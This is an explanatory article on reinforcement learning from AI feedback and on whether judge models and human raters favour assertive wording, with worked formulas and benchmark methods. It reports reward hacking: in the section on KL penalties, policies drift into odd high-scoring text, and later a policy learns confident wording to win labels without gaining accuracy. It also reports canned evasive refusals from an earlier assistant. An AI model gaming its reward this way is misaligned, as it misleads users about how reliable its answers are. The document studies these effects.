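# Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback and the Effect of Assertive Wording on Preference Labels

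## How does a language model's judgement become a training signal?

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model on the choices of another language model, the judge, which compares pairs of answers. It is a variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people make those choices. The AI version appeals to developers because human labels are slow and expensive to collect. However, the trained model then depends on what the judge favours, which may include things other than quality. One possibility is assertiveness, meaning how sure an answer sounds, whether or not it is accurate. A judge might reward confident wording, it might mark down hedged wording, and the trained model might learn either preference. These are three separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

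The method comes from Anthropic. In *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a language model labelled answers for harmlessness, while people still labelled for helpfulness. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), from Google, replaced the human labels altogether and described the procedure in enough detail to follow by hand.

RLHF and RLAIF both start from a model that has already been trained in two stages. Pre-training on a huge body of text teaches it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Supervised fine-tuning on example answers then teaches it to respond to instructions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives two reasons for training the model further. Tone, harmlessness and creativity have no single correct answer to imitate, and people find it much easier to compare two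 answers than to write an ideal one.

### Labelling a pair

Labelling begins with two answers to the same prompt, usually sampled from the model that is about to undergo training. The judge then gets a prompt of its own. In the version of Lee and colleagues this holds instructions on what makes a good answer, sometimes a few worked examples, the text with the two candidates numbered 1 and 2, and a closing stub such as "Preferred Summary=". The stub leaves the judge one token to supply. The researchers do not wait for it to write anything. They read off the log-probabilities $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ that the judge assigns to the tokens "1" and "2" and rescale them so that the two probabilities add up to one:

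$$P(1) = \frac{e^{\ell_1}}{e^{\ell_1} + e^{\ell_2}}$$

The result is a soft label, for example 0.6 against 0.4. A hard label would record only the winner, as 1 against 0. (The 0.6 measures how decided the judge is between the two answers. It has nothing to do with how sure either answer sounds.)

The order of the candidates affects which one a judge chooses. Lee and colleagues showed each pair of summaries to three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model in both orders and counted how often the model chose the same position both times, and therefore a different summary. The largest model did so on 18% of pairs, the middle one on 21% and the smallest on 56%. In these cases, the largest model chose the first position 94% of the time, while the two smaller models nearly always chose the second. To correct for this, the researchers queried the judge twice for every pair, reversing the order the second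 time, and averaged the two results.

In this example with invented numbers, a judge compares A and B, two summaries of the same Reddit post. With A in slot 1, the judge gives the token "1" a log-probability of −0.40 and the token "2" one of −1.30, which rescale to probabilities of 0.711 for A and 0.289 for B. With B in slot 1, it gives "1" a log-probability of −0.80 and "2" one of −0.70, or 0.475 for B and 0.525 for A. The preference label is the average over the two orders, 0.618 for A and 0.382 for B. The judge favours A in both orders but by less when A comes second, as one would expect if it leans towards the first slot.

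Reversing the order of the answers and averaging the results corrects for position bias because each answer appears once in each position. An answer's other properties are the same in both orders, so if A scores higher partly because it is longer, or because it states flatly what B hedges, that advantage remains in the average.

Lee and colleagues also had the judge write out its reasons before giving its preference. With short instructions, this raised its agreement with human labels on summaries from 76.1% to 77.5%. Worked examples did not improve agreement on summaries, and adding eight of them to detailed instructions lowered it from 77.4% to 69.8%.

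### The reward model

Reinforcement learning continually produces new answers that each need a score, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, on the judge's labels. It is typically a pre-trained language model whose output layer has been replaced with one that produces a single number, $r(x,y)$, for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$.

The labels concern pairs and the scores concern single answers, so something has to connect them. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

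$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches one as A's score rises further above B's. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it, as Liu and colleagues note. A reward therefore has meaning only in comparison with another reward for the same prompt.

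Training adjusts the reward model to make its predicted probabilities match the judge's. If $p$ is the soft label for A and $\Delta$ is the gap $r(x,A) - r(x,B)$, the cross-entropy loss for the pair is

$$L = -\,p \log \sigma(\Delta) \;-\; (1-p)\log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

Suppose the untrained reward model scores A at 0.3 and B at 0.5. The gap of −0.2 implies a 45% chance that A wins, compared with the judge's label of 61.8%, which gives a loss of 0.72. Training raises A's score and lowers B's. For this pair alone, the loss is lowest, at 0.67, when A's score exceeds B's by log(0.618/0.382), or 0.48.

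With a hard label, the loss keeps falling as the score gap grows, so a narrow verdict has the same effect on training as a decisive one. Bai and colleagues found that soft labels gave much better results than hard ones. They suspected this was because the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that verdicts at 70% were right about 70% of the time. When the judge wrote out its reasoning before choosing, this calibration was lost. Its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and models trained on them drifted towards extreme answers. As a crude fix, Bai and colleagues clamped every such label to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the loss on a label in that range is lowest at a score gap of no more than 0.41.

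The reward model receives the judge's labels without any reasons, even when the judge has written some. It learns from many thousands of pairs which features are more common in the preferred texts, and if confident phrasing is one of them, confident phrasing will raise the score.

### Training against the score

The model under training, called the policy, now writes answers and the reward model scores them. Training shifts the policy's probabilities towards answers that score well. Left to itself this goes wrong, because the reward model is only an approximation, and a policy can drift into odd text that happens to score highly, a failure known as reward hacking. The objective therefore includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Lee and colleagues write it as

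$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(1-\beta)\, r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{SFT}\big)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $\pi_{SFT}$ is the model as supervised fine-tuning left it. The last term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence: take the policy's own answers, ask how many times likelier the policy makes each one than the starting model did, and average the logarithms. It is zero when the two models behave identically. The weight $\beta$ sets how much drift costs, and Lee and colleagues used 0.05.

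Liu and colleagues give the exact solution to this objective. The best possible policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $\exp(r/\tau)$ and rescales, where $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty relative to the reward. For the pair above, with a score gap of 0.48, a $\tau$ of 1 would multiply the odds of writing A rather than B by 1.6, which is the judge's own odds. Lee and colleagues chose a weighting that makes $\tau$ 0.05/0.95, which raises the factor to more than 9,000 and turns a verdict of 62 to 38 into something close to a rule. Actual training may stop far short of this limit, and Lee and colleagues picked their final models from intermediate checkpoints, partly by reading samples. But the penalty gives only limited protection. Even with it, their summaries often ended in stray full stops and spaces, possibly because of reward hacking, and they removed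 these before showing the summaries to raters.

Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO uses the exact solution above to rewrite the score in terms of the policy's own probabilities, then fits the policy directly to the labelled pairs. The labels are the same, so they still reflect whatever the judge favours.

Lee and colleagues proposed a different short cut, direct RLAIF, in which the judge itself supplies the reward during training. It sees one answer at a time, with an instruction to rate it from 1 to 10, and the researchers read the probability of each of the ten score tokens. The rating is the weighted average

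$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid y, x)$$

which they then rescale to run from −1 to 1. If the judge puts 10% on a score of 6, 30% on 7, 40% on 8 and 20% on 9, the average is 7.7 and the reward, on a linear rescaling, is about 0.49. One motive was staleness. A reward model learns from answers that the starting model wrote, and as the policy changes, its answers look less and less like those. A judge that reads the policy's current output does not depend on an old sample of it. In a side-by-side comparison of summaries, with the smallest PaLM 2 as the judge in both cases, raters preferred the direct version 60% of the time over the version with a reward model. The direct version has no second candidate, though, and so no order to reverse and no rival answer to set a confident claim against.

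### Constitutional AI and the comparison with human labels

Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that was harmless without being evasive. Their earlier model, trained on human labels, tended to give canned refusals to sensitive questions. They traced this to the crowdworkers who labelled its answers and had rewarded evasiveness, so the raters' habits had influenced a model before any AI judge was involved.

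They replaced the human labels of harm with a list of 16 written principles, the "constitution". In a supervised phase, a model criticised and revised its own answers using these principles, and the revisions became training examples. In the reinforcement learning phase, the judge was given two answers, labelled (A) and (B), and one principle drawn at random, and its probabilities for the two letters became the label. The judge produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons, which the team combined with 135,296 human helpfulness comparisons to train a single reward model. Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than assistants trained on human labels alone, and it was almost never evasive. When trained for too long, it added boilerplate comfort to its answers, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

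Because that reward model mixed both kinds of label, the experiment could not show how AI labels compare with human ones. Lee and colleagues ran that comparison on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. They took answer pairs that already had human labels, had the largest PaLM 2 model label the same pairs, and trained one policy on each set of labels. Human raters compared the policies' answers with each other and with those of the supervised baseline, the model before reinforcement learning. Both trained policies wrote longer summaries than the baseline, and raters tend to prefer longer answers, so the team also estimated what the raters' preferences would have been at equal length.

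| Measure | Task | As rated | At equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF preferred to baseline | Summaries | 71% | 59% |
| RLHF preferred to baseline | Summaries | 73% | 61% |
| RLAIF preferred to baseline | Helpful dialogue | 63% | 61% |
| RLHF preferred to baseline | Helpful dialogue | 64% | 61% |
| Harmless answers, RLAIF | Harmless dialogue | 88% | 91% |
| Harmless answers, RLHF | Harmless dialogue | 76% | 78% |
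| Harmless answers, baseline | Harmless dialogue | 64% | 64% |

On summaries and helpful dialogue, the AI labels did as well as the human ones, and raters split almost evenly in head-to-head comparisons. On harmlessness, the AI labels did better. An AI label cost an estimated 6 US cents, against 67 for a human one. These results are for models that are now several generations old, and they matter mainly because they are the reason the method spread. The length column shows that more than half of the margin over an even split on summaries disappears once length is equal, so for both kinds of label much of that margin came from a surface property of the text.

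A length preference is easy to detect by counting characters, but the way Lee and colleagues chose their judge would not have caught a subtler preference. They scored each judge and each prompt by agreement with human labels, which is the share of pairs where the judge gave the higher probability of being better to the answer a person had picked. On summaries, the largest PaLM 2 reached 78.0%, the middle size 73.8% and the smallest 62.7%. An earlier estimate put agreement between human raters on that dataset at 73–77%, so 78% looks about as good as a judge could get.

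But measuring agreement treats the human label as correct. If both summaries in each pair are equally accurate and people always pick the one that sounds surer, a judge with the same preference will match every label, while a judge without it will match about half and look worse. Selecting judges by agreement can therefore favour judges that share people's biases, and it can never expose those biases. The win rates have the same limitation because they also measure human preferences. In a separate test by Lee and colleagues, raters ranked 70 pairs of summaries from the two policies for accuracy, coverage and coherence, without knowing which policy had produced each summary. The test found no significant difference, but a sample that small could have revealed only a large one.

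Agreement with people also did not always predict which labels would train the better policy. Lee and colleagues trained two summarising policies, using labels from a different judge prompt for each. The reward model that agreed more with human preferences (77.9% against 74.2%) produced the policy that raters liked less. They warn that a judge's biases may pass into its labels and grow in the trained policy, and they regard trained human experts as the gold standard for medicine, law and employment.

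### AI feedback in 2025 and 2026

Later systems use judge models for only part of the reward. Developers now prefer to have a program check answers where possible, as in much of mathematics and coding, an approach called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. Judge models score the other answers, increasingly using a rubric, a written list of criteria. *Enhancing Rubric-based RL via Self-Distillation* describes the general pattern for tasks such as medical consultation and long-form writing, in which a judge model scores the answer on each criterion and the scores are combined into one number for training.

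The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes such a system in some detail. Unit tests and other automatic checks supply rewards for code. One judge model decides whether an answer has followed instructions too subtle for a program to verify, and an extra check looks for answers that falsely claim to have complied. Another judge model reviews answers sentence by sentence and flags factual claims that the provided material does not support. In safety training, a judge decides whether an attack on the model has succeeded.

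Kimi K2 judges its own answers to open-ended requests, where helpfulness, creativity and depth of reasoning matter. One copy of the model writes several answers, and another, the critic, ranks them by comparing them in pairs. The critic uses core rubrics that express the company's general values, prescriptive rubrics meant to prevent reward hacking, and rubrics that human annotators wrote for particular kinds of request. Some rubrics can be mandatory, but the critic can weigh the rubrics against what the report calls its "internal priors". Its unexamined preferences can therefore affect the ranking, as they can when a model is simply asked which answer is better.

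As a safeguard, Moonshot keeps retraining the critic on tasks with checkable answers throughout reinforcement learning, hoping that its improved judgement will carry over to other tasks. If the critic favours a confident but wrong answer to a mathematics problem, this training corrects it. Essays and advice provide no such correction, so the critic's rankings of them depend only on what it learned elsewhere.

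## What is assertiveness, and when does it distort a preference label?

Assertiveness is how sure an answer sounds. An essay or a piece of advice can sound more or less sure while making the same claim, so a wrong answer can be much more assertive than a right one.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) gives three versions of the correct answer to a question about the capital of Mauritania. "It's Nouakchott" is a plain statement. "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott" adds a strengthener, wording that expresses certainty, and "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott" adds a weakener, wording that expresses doubt. Linguists call these additions epistemic markers because they express the speaker's commitment to a claim without changing the claim. The researchers read answers from nine language models in 2023 and catalogued 76 strengtheners and 105 weakeners.

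Readers treat a plain statement much like a confident one, even though it has no marker of certainty. In one of the paper's experiments, people relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers strengthened with words like "certainly", but much less often on answers that included "I'm not sure". A judge model might also react more to added doubt than to added certainty.

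Assertiveness also comes in degrees. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a prompt for a language model to rate a statement from 0.0 to 1.0 on "how strongly and confidently the statement presents its arguments". The prompt ranks "almost certain" above "very good chance", and "probably not" above "unlikely". The second example shows that a denial can be as assertive as a claim. The researchers checked the model's ratings against human ones.

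### Properties that vary with tone

Length is the most obvious property that varies with tone. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told models to sound uncertain and got shorter answers with fewer factual claims. But adding "I'm not completely certain, but" to a finished answer makes it longer. Hedged answers can therefore be shorter or longer, depending on how the hedging was introduced. Judges also differ in how they respond to length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared five judges on pairs in which one answer was a longer version of the other. Three preferred the longer answer, Claude leaned towards the shorter one, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. A researcher who wants to subtract the effect of length therefore has to measure it for the judge being used.

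Complexity means using long words and technical terms. Hosking and colleagues varied it separately from assertiveness, but their raters tended to judge simple answers as less assertive and unassertive answers as less complex.

Refusal is declining to answer at all. The instruction to sound uncertain raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Refusal lowered the raters' overall scores more than any of the nine other faults that Hosking and colleagues tracked, so refusals that aren't counted separately would look like a penalty for hedging. Hedging can also be hard to distinguish from refusal, because one common weakener is "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", followed by a definite answer. The 0-to-1 rating prompt, by contrast, gives the maximum score to an answer that dodges the question.

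*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark that treats authority and assertiveness as separate biases. "Undoubtedly, 0.11 is greater than 0.9" is assertive, while introducing the same false claim with "According to the *Principles of Numeric Hierarchy* (Vol. 4)" appeals to the authority of an outside source. A judge may respond to the two in opposite ways. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, added invented citations to answers and found that judge models of 2026 penalised the answers that had them. The judges may have been right to do so, since the citations were fake and some were implausible.

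Stated numerical confidence, such as "I am 80% sure", can be checked, because about eighty of a hundred such answers should be right. "Certainly" has no agreed number attached. Assertive wording and numerical confidence can occur together, as in "I'm 100% certain", but assertive wording doesn't always express high confidence in an outcome. A forecaster who says flatly that the chance of rain is 30% is being assertive about an uncertain event.

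### How tone could reach the label

A model that knows a subject well will more often be right about it, and it may also write about it with more assurance. Its knowledge therefore affects both the correctness of an answer and its tone, and each of these might affect the judge's label:

```
                 ┌──> correctness ──┐
  model's        │                  │
  knowledge ─────┤                  ├──> preference label
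                 │                  │
                 └──> tone ─────────┘
```

A model's knowledge affects its tone to the extent that the model hedges when it is unsure. Tone affects the label only if the judge would give a different verdict on the same content in different wording. The judge might like a confident style for its own sake, or might take a confident claim to be true. In both cases, the label changes even though the correctness of the content does not.

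If we remove the arrow from tone to the label, so that the judge ignores tone, confident answers will still win more often because they are more often right. A correlation between tone and preference is therefore weak evidence of bias. Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between rated assertiveness and overall quality scores, but they acknowledge that they could not tell which influenced the other. Assertiveness might raise an answer's quality score, or raters might judge an answer to be more assertive because they already think it is good.

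The JudgeBiasBench team define bias in a way that avoids this problem. They write a verdict as a function of several inputs, which for a pair of answers A and B comes to

$$J = f\big(Q_A, Q_B;\; Z_A, Z_B;\; C\big)$$

where $Q$ is how well an answer does the task, $Z$ is everything about it that is irrelevant to the task, such as tone or formatting, and $C$ is the surrounding context, such as a note that most people prefer B. Judgement bias is a systematic change in the verdict when $Z$ or $C$ changes and $Q$ stays the same. Judgement error is a failure to estimate $Q$, because the judge lacks the knowledge or the reasoning ability. A judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36, with a fluent but false explanation, has made an error. If the same judge prefers "undoubtedly 7" to "I think it's 6", that one verdict could be either. Showing it both answers as plain statements helps to settle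 the matter. If it still picks 7, it has made an error, and if it switches to 6, the wording probably swayed it.

Hosking and colleagues call assertiveness a confounder, which is accurate when tone is correlated with correctness and also affects the label itself. An estimate of how much a judge values correctness will then attribute some of tone's effect to correctness unless tone is held fixed. In the diagram, knowledge is the common cause, and holding tone fixed blocks the path from knowledge through tone to the label. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) use the term more narrowly in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, where confounding concerns "who scores the texts and not their contents". Their example is a medical expert who asks specialised questions, so receives answers full of jargon, and also likes jargon. The expert's background affects both which texts are scored and what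 scores they get. This kind of confounding does not occur when one judge model labels answers to a fixed list of prompts. It could occur when a model ranks its own answers, as Kimi K2 does, because one false belief could produce both a confident wrong answer and a high ranking for it.

"Spurious cue" is the more precise term for a feature that predicts the label without causing it. Even if the judge ignores tone, a reward model trained on its labels may learn to score confident wording higher. The labels are then sound, and the reward model is biased. If the judge does respond to tone, a reward model that learns to do the same has fit the labels correctly and the bias comes from the judge, so the two cases need different fixes.

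More data will not always separate the effect of correctness from the effect of tone. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar show that separating the effects of two features requires every combination of them to have some chance of appearing. If a dataset has no confident wrong answers and no hedged right ones, it is impossible to tell from the labels whether the judge was following correctness or tone, however many labels there are. If such answers are rare, the estimate needs a great many labels. Most experiments on assertiveness therefore create the missing combinations.

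### Is tone evidence?

One can object that a judge has good reason to consider tone. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues gave their nine models four-option multiple-choice questions. Answers with strengtheners were right 53% of the time and answers with weakeners 32%, against 25% for guessing. Both rates are low, but the difference shows that tone gave some indication of whether an answer was right.

Suppose a judge knows nothing about the subject and has to choose between one confident and one hedged answer, and that whether one is right is independent of whether the other is. The confident answer alone is right with probability 0.53 × 0.68, and the hedged answer alone with probability 0.47 × 0.32. If exactly one of them is right, choosing the confident one succeeds with probability

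$$\frac{0.53 \times 0.68}{0.53 \times 0.68 + 0.47 \times 0.32} = \frac{0.3604}{0.5108} \approx 0.71$$

That is much better than a coin toss, and a judge with nothing else to go on would be foolish to ignore it. (In the remaining 49% of pairs, both answers are right or both are wrong, and tone cannot pick a winner on correctness.)

The 71% is probably too high for preference labelling, because the two answers in a pair respond to the same question. If a model were confident and right on every easy question, and hesitant and wrong on every hard one, tone would predict correctness perfectly over the whole test. But it wouldn't help a labeller choose within a pair, since both answers would be confident or both would be hesitant. Some of the gap between 53% and 32% probably comes from such differences in difficulty between questions.

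A judge with knowledge of its own should also give tone only limited weight. The figures above favour the confident answer by odds of about 2.4 to 1. Suppose the judge's own reading of the content gives the hedged answer a 90% chance of being right, which is odds of 9 to 1 in its favour. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, combining them lowers that chance to 79%. Tone should therefore make the judge less certain in this case but should not change its choice. It should change the choice only if the judge's confidence in the hedged answer, based on content alone, is below about 71%.

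Actual judges partly follow this pattern. Lukassen and colleagues tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed option instead of writing text. In most of their bias tests, an irrelevant cue reversed 30% of the verdicts given with a probability below 0.6, and 3% of those above 0.9. But giving the better answer an emotional tone or an invented citation reversed even confident verdicts, which a sensible weighing of weak evidence would not do.

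In some tasks, tone is irrelevant to the judge's verdict. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced a benchmark called EMBER. In one of its tasks, the judge is given a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and marks the candidate as correct or incorrect. If the reference is "Nouakchott", then "I'm not sure, but it's Nouakchott" matches it as well as "It's Nouakchott" does, so a judge that marks the two differently has made a mistake.

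The strongest reply to the objection is that the 71% describes models that nobody had trained against this judge. Once training on the labels rewards confident wording, a policy can raise its score by changing its wording, which is much easier than learning more facts.

Suppose a model gives 500 confident answers, of which 265 (53%) are right, and 500 hedged ones, of which 160 (32%) are right. Training then makes it write 400 of the hedged answers in a confident tone, regardless of whether they are right. It now gives 900 confident answers, of which 393 (44%) are right. By the same calculation as before, choosing the confident answer now has a success rate of 62%. The chance that two randomly drawn answers differ in tone has also fallen, from about 50% to about 18%. Once training has converted the last 100 hedged answers, every answer is confident and tone carries no information. The model's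 overall accuracy is still 42.5%, as it was at the start, but users can no longer treat hedging as a warning that an answer is more likely to be wrong.

An assertive tone can be reasonable evidence for a judge that is only evaluating a model, but rewarding it can be harmful when the judge's verdicts are used for training. Tone distorts a label when it shifts the label more than its value as evidence justifies. During training, that value shrinks as the policy adapts.

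### How researchers measure the effect

The ideal test uses a counterfactual pair, which is two versions of one answer that differ only in the property being tested. The judge compares each version with the same competing answer, not with the other version, and gives a separate verdict each time. Researchers can approximate such a pair in several ways, but each has drawbacks.

Hosking and colleagues changed the tone through the system prompt, a hidden instruction placed before the user's request. One prompt asked the model to be "cautious, defensive and uncertain", as if it did not know the topic, and another asked it to be authoritative and persuasive. The answers read naturally, but the model writes a new one each time, and the content changes with the tone. One model, prompted to sound uncertain, answered a question about how to make sloe gin by saying it knew little about it and explaining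 how to make ordinary gin. Because of such changes, the researchers annotated 300 examples themselves for each type of error to estimate the true error rates. They found fewer factual errors in the uncertain answers than in the ordinary ones, apparently because the uncertain answers were shorter and contained fewer claims.

Inserting markers into a finished answer leaves the claim intact. EMBER took the 20 most frequent strengtheners and the 20 most frequent weakeners from the work of Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, sampled them in proportion to their frequency, and had GPT-4o work them into existing answers. People then checked the results. Some of the resulting sentences are odd, such as "5 seconds is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds". A judge could mark that sentence down as bad English, and the experiment would mistakenly record this as a reaction to confidence.

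In counterfactual rewriting, a language model rephrases the whole answer, which should read better than an inserted phrase. For JudgeBiasBench, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote pairs in which people had already chosen the better answer. It removed or weakened assertive wording in the better answer and added it to the worse one. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then judged the new pairs, and the team kept only those where it still agreed with the original human choice. Of 500 pairs sampled for assertiveness, 351 remained. Two people examined 16 of these and found that 15 had the intended tone and 15 had kept the original order of quality. If Gemini 2.5 Pro itself favours confident wording, this filter will have removed some of the pairs where that wording was most persuasive, and the benchmark may then understate the bias.

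Regression works with answers as they come, without rewriting any. People or a model rate the tone $t$ and the quality $q$ of each answer, and the analyst estimates how much each contributes to the verdicts:

$$\log \frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = \beta_q\,(q_A - q_B) + \beta_t\,(t_A - t_B)$$

Without the last term, this is the Bradley-Terry model with a reward of $\beta_q q$. If $\beta_t$ is 0.5 and A scores two points higher on a five-point scale of assertiveness, the log-odds rise by 1, and two answers of equal quality receive a label of 73% to 27% in favor of A. Estimating $\beta_t$ accurately requires accurate quality ratings. Crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues overlooked more factual errors when an answer was assertive. If ratings like theirs supply $q$, the quality score already includes part of the effect of tone, and the estimate of $\beta_t$ will be too low.

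### Verdict switch rate and bias sensitivity rate

Once a judge has seen both versions of each item, someone has to count the changes. The verdict switch rate (VSR), which the EMBER researchers introduced, is the share of all verdicts that change when only the wording changes. The bias sensitivity rate (BSR), from JudgeBiasBench, is the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong once the misleading property is present:

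$$\text{VSR} = \frac{n_{C \to W} + n_{W \to C}}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{BSR} = \frac{n_{C \to W}}{n_C}$$

Here $N$ is the number of items, $n_C$ is the number of originally correct verdicts, and the arrows mark changes from correct to wrong and from wrong to correct. In this invented example, a judge compares 100 pairs before and after a rewrite:

| | Correct after rewrite | Wrong after rewrite | Total |
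|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before rewrite | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Wrong before rewrite | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 74 | 26 | 100 |

Eighteen of the 100 verdicts changed, so the VSR is 18%. Twelve of the 80 correct verdicts became wrong, so the BSR is 15%. Accuracy fell by only 6 points, from 80% to 74%, because the other six changes made wrong verdicts correct.

The BSR leaves out the 20 pairs that the judge got wrong from the start, since those may be errors of knowledge. The VSR includes them but ignores whether a change makes the verdict right or wrong. A second judge with nine changes each way would also have a VSR of 18%, with no loss of accuracy. Llama-3-8B's changes were nearly balanced in this way in EMBER when both answers carried a weakener. It changed 22.1% of its verdicts, while its accuracy rose by 1.9 points.

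The BSR can mislead in a similar way, because it counts labels that change from right to wrong but omits those that change from wrong to right. JudgeBiasBench therefore reports changes in both directions and applies McNemar's test to check whether one direction outnumbers the other by more than chance would explain. For the table above, the test statistic is $(|12-6|-1)^2/(12+6)$, or 1.4, well below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. With ten times as many pairs in the same proportions, it would be 19.3. For one reward model in the benchmark, a BSR of 11.4% over all types of bias came from 288 changes for the worse, against 243 for the better, a difference that narrowly missed significance.

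### Pitfalls

Rewriting an answer in a different tone may also change its substance. Lukassen and colleagues used pairs in which both answers were correct and one was clearer. When they rewrote the clearer answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, the accuracy of a typical typed decision model fell from 99% to 42%. The drop may not all be bias, because an angry rewrite of an explanation of fractions may well be less clear, and clarity was what made the answer better. Among ordinary judge models, the particular prompt explained 90% of the variation in which verdicts changed, so some rewrites swayed nearly every judge and others almost none. This also suggests that some rewrites changed more than the tone. They conclude that only human judgements of the same items could show whether the rewrites had altered the substance.

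JudgeBiasBench makes the better answer less assertive and the worse one more assertive. This is a good way to find out whether tone can mislead a judge, but because both answers change at once, it does not show whether the judge rewarded confidence or penalised its absence. A judge that gives extra credit for strengtheners and ignores weakeners could produce the same result as one that ignores strengtheners and marks weakeners down.

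| Wording of the two answers | Accuracy of the judge that rewards confidence | Accuracy of the judge that penalises hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Both plain | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong answer strengthened, right answer plain | 65% | 80% |
| Wrong answer plain, right answer hedged | 80% | 65% |
| Wrong answer strengthened, right answer hedged | 65% | 65% |

The two rows above the last one distinguish between them, but the last row does not. EMBER's second task has this full structure, with each of the two answers strengthened, weakened or plain, which gives nine combinations. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes a simpler test that raises the confidence of only one candidate and allows ties. With an ordinary judging prompt, this raised the probability of a verdict for that candidate by 4 to 11 percentage points. Allowing ties lets a judge move from a win to a tie, a change that a forced choice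 may hide.

When a test adds a cue to one of two answers, the result depends on which answer gets it. A judge that is biased against the cue will look very accurate if the cue is always on the worse answer. In the tests with invented citations, the accuracy of the median typed decision model rose from 66% to 81% when the citation was on the worse answer and fell to 41% when it was on the better one. Running only the first version would have suggested that citations improve judgement. Similarly, a test that adds "undoubtedly" only to wrong answers will not detect a judge's bias against the word.

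Finally, some verdicts change for reasons unrelated to tone, such as position bias. According to *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), swapping the order of the two answers changed 14.7% of the verdicts of MiniMax-M2.7, a fairly strong judge, and 32% of those of the small Qwen3-1.7B. An experimenter who lets the order differ between the original and rewritten versions will count such changes as effects of wording. The EMBER researchers averaged over both orders, as Lee and colleagues did.

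Randomness can also change a verdict, since a judge may answer the same prompt differently the second time. To correct for this, Lukassen and colleagues sent each original prompt twice and subtracted the rate of change on repetition from the rate of change after the cue. They call the difference the excess. On real user questions, GPT-6.1 Sol repeated 98.2% of its verdicts and Claude Haiku 5.5 repeated 90.7%. A VSR of 18% would therefore mean an excess of about 16 points for a judge as consistent as GPT-6.1 Sol and about 9 for one as consistent as Claude Haiku 5.5. They call the effect a bias only if the entire 95% confidence interval of the excess lies above 5 points. By the raw rate of change, the median typed decision model looked more robust than the median 2026 judge model in eight of eleven tests, but by the excess it did so in only three.

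## Do human raters favour assertive answers?

Human raters mark down answers that sound unsure, but it is less clear that they reward answers for sounding especially confident. Their preferences matter for RLAIF because choosing AI judges by their agreement with human labels favours judges with the same preferences.

The research began with two papers that seem to disagree. Hosking and colleagues found in 2023 that people trust assertive text too much. Zhou and colleagues, who compiled the catalogue of strengtheners and weakeners, found in 2024 that people penalise expressions of doubt but don't prefer added certainty.

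### Missed errors in assertive answers

Hosking and colleagues first had crowdworkers check 900 ordinary answers (news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides) for ten kinds of error. A separate group of crowdworkers scored the same answers from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they thought important. Factual errors lowered the scores much less than refusals did. The raters either did not mind factual errors much or did not notice them.

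To check that raters were paying attention, the researchers included some answers to the wrong prompt. Raters correctly scored these lower than the other answer in the pair more than 97% of the time. But the people checking for errors also marked them as less factual, although their instructions were to judge the facts regardless of the request. A bad overall impression seems to have influenced their judgement of the facts.

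The second experiment varied the tone. Five models answered prompts of the same kinds, some with the uncertain or authoritative hidden prompt and some with none. Another hidden prompt asked for simple words, as if to a child, and a fourth asked for an expert's technical language. One group of crowdworkers scored the quality of the 1,500 outputs, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex they were. Nobody could join more than one group, so rating an answer's tone could not affect the same person's quality score.

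The error-checkers were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and the median pay in the study was more than £13 an hour. At that rate, they had less than three minutes to check two answers for seven kinds of error, so few can have looked up much.

As the tone became more assertive, the crowdworkers' factual error rate fell, while the rate in the 300 examples that the researchers checked themselves rose:

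| Hidden prompt | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Answers with factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported factual errors at more than half the researchers' rate in uncertain answers, about a fifth of it in ordinary ones and less than a tenth in authoritative ones. The pattern was similar for answers that misrepresented the text in the prompt. Complexity had no such effect. Crowdworkers reported factual errors about as often in simple answers as in complex ones (5.1% and 4.4%), while the researchers found them more often in the simple ones (25.0% and 18.6%).

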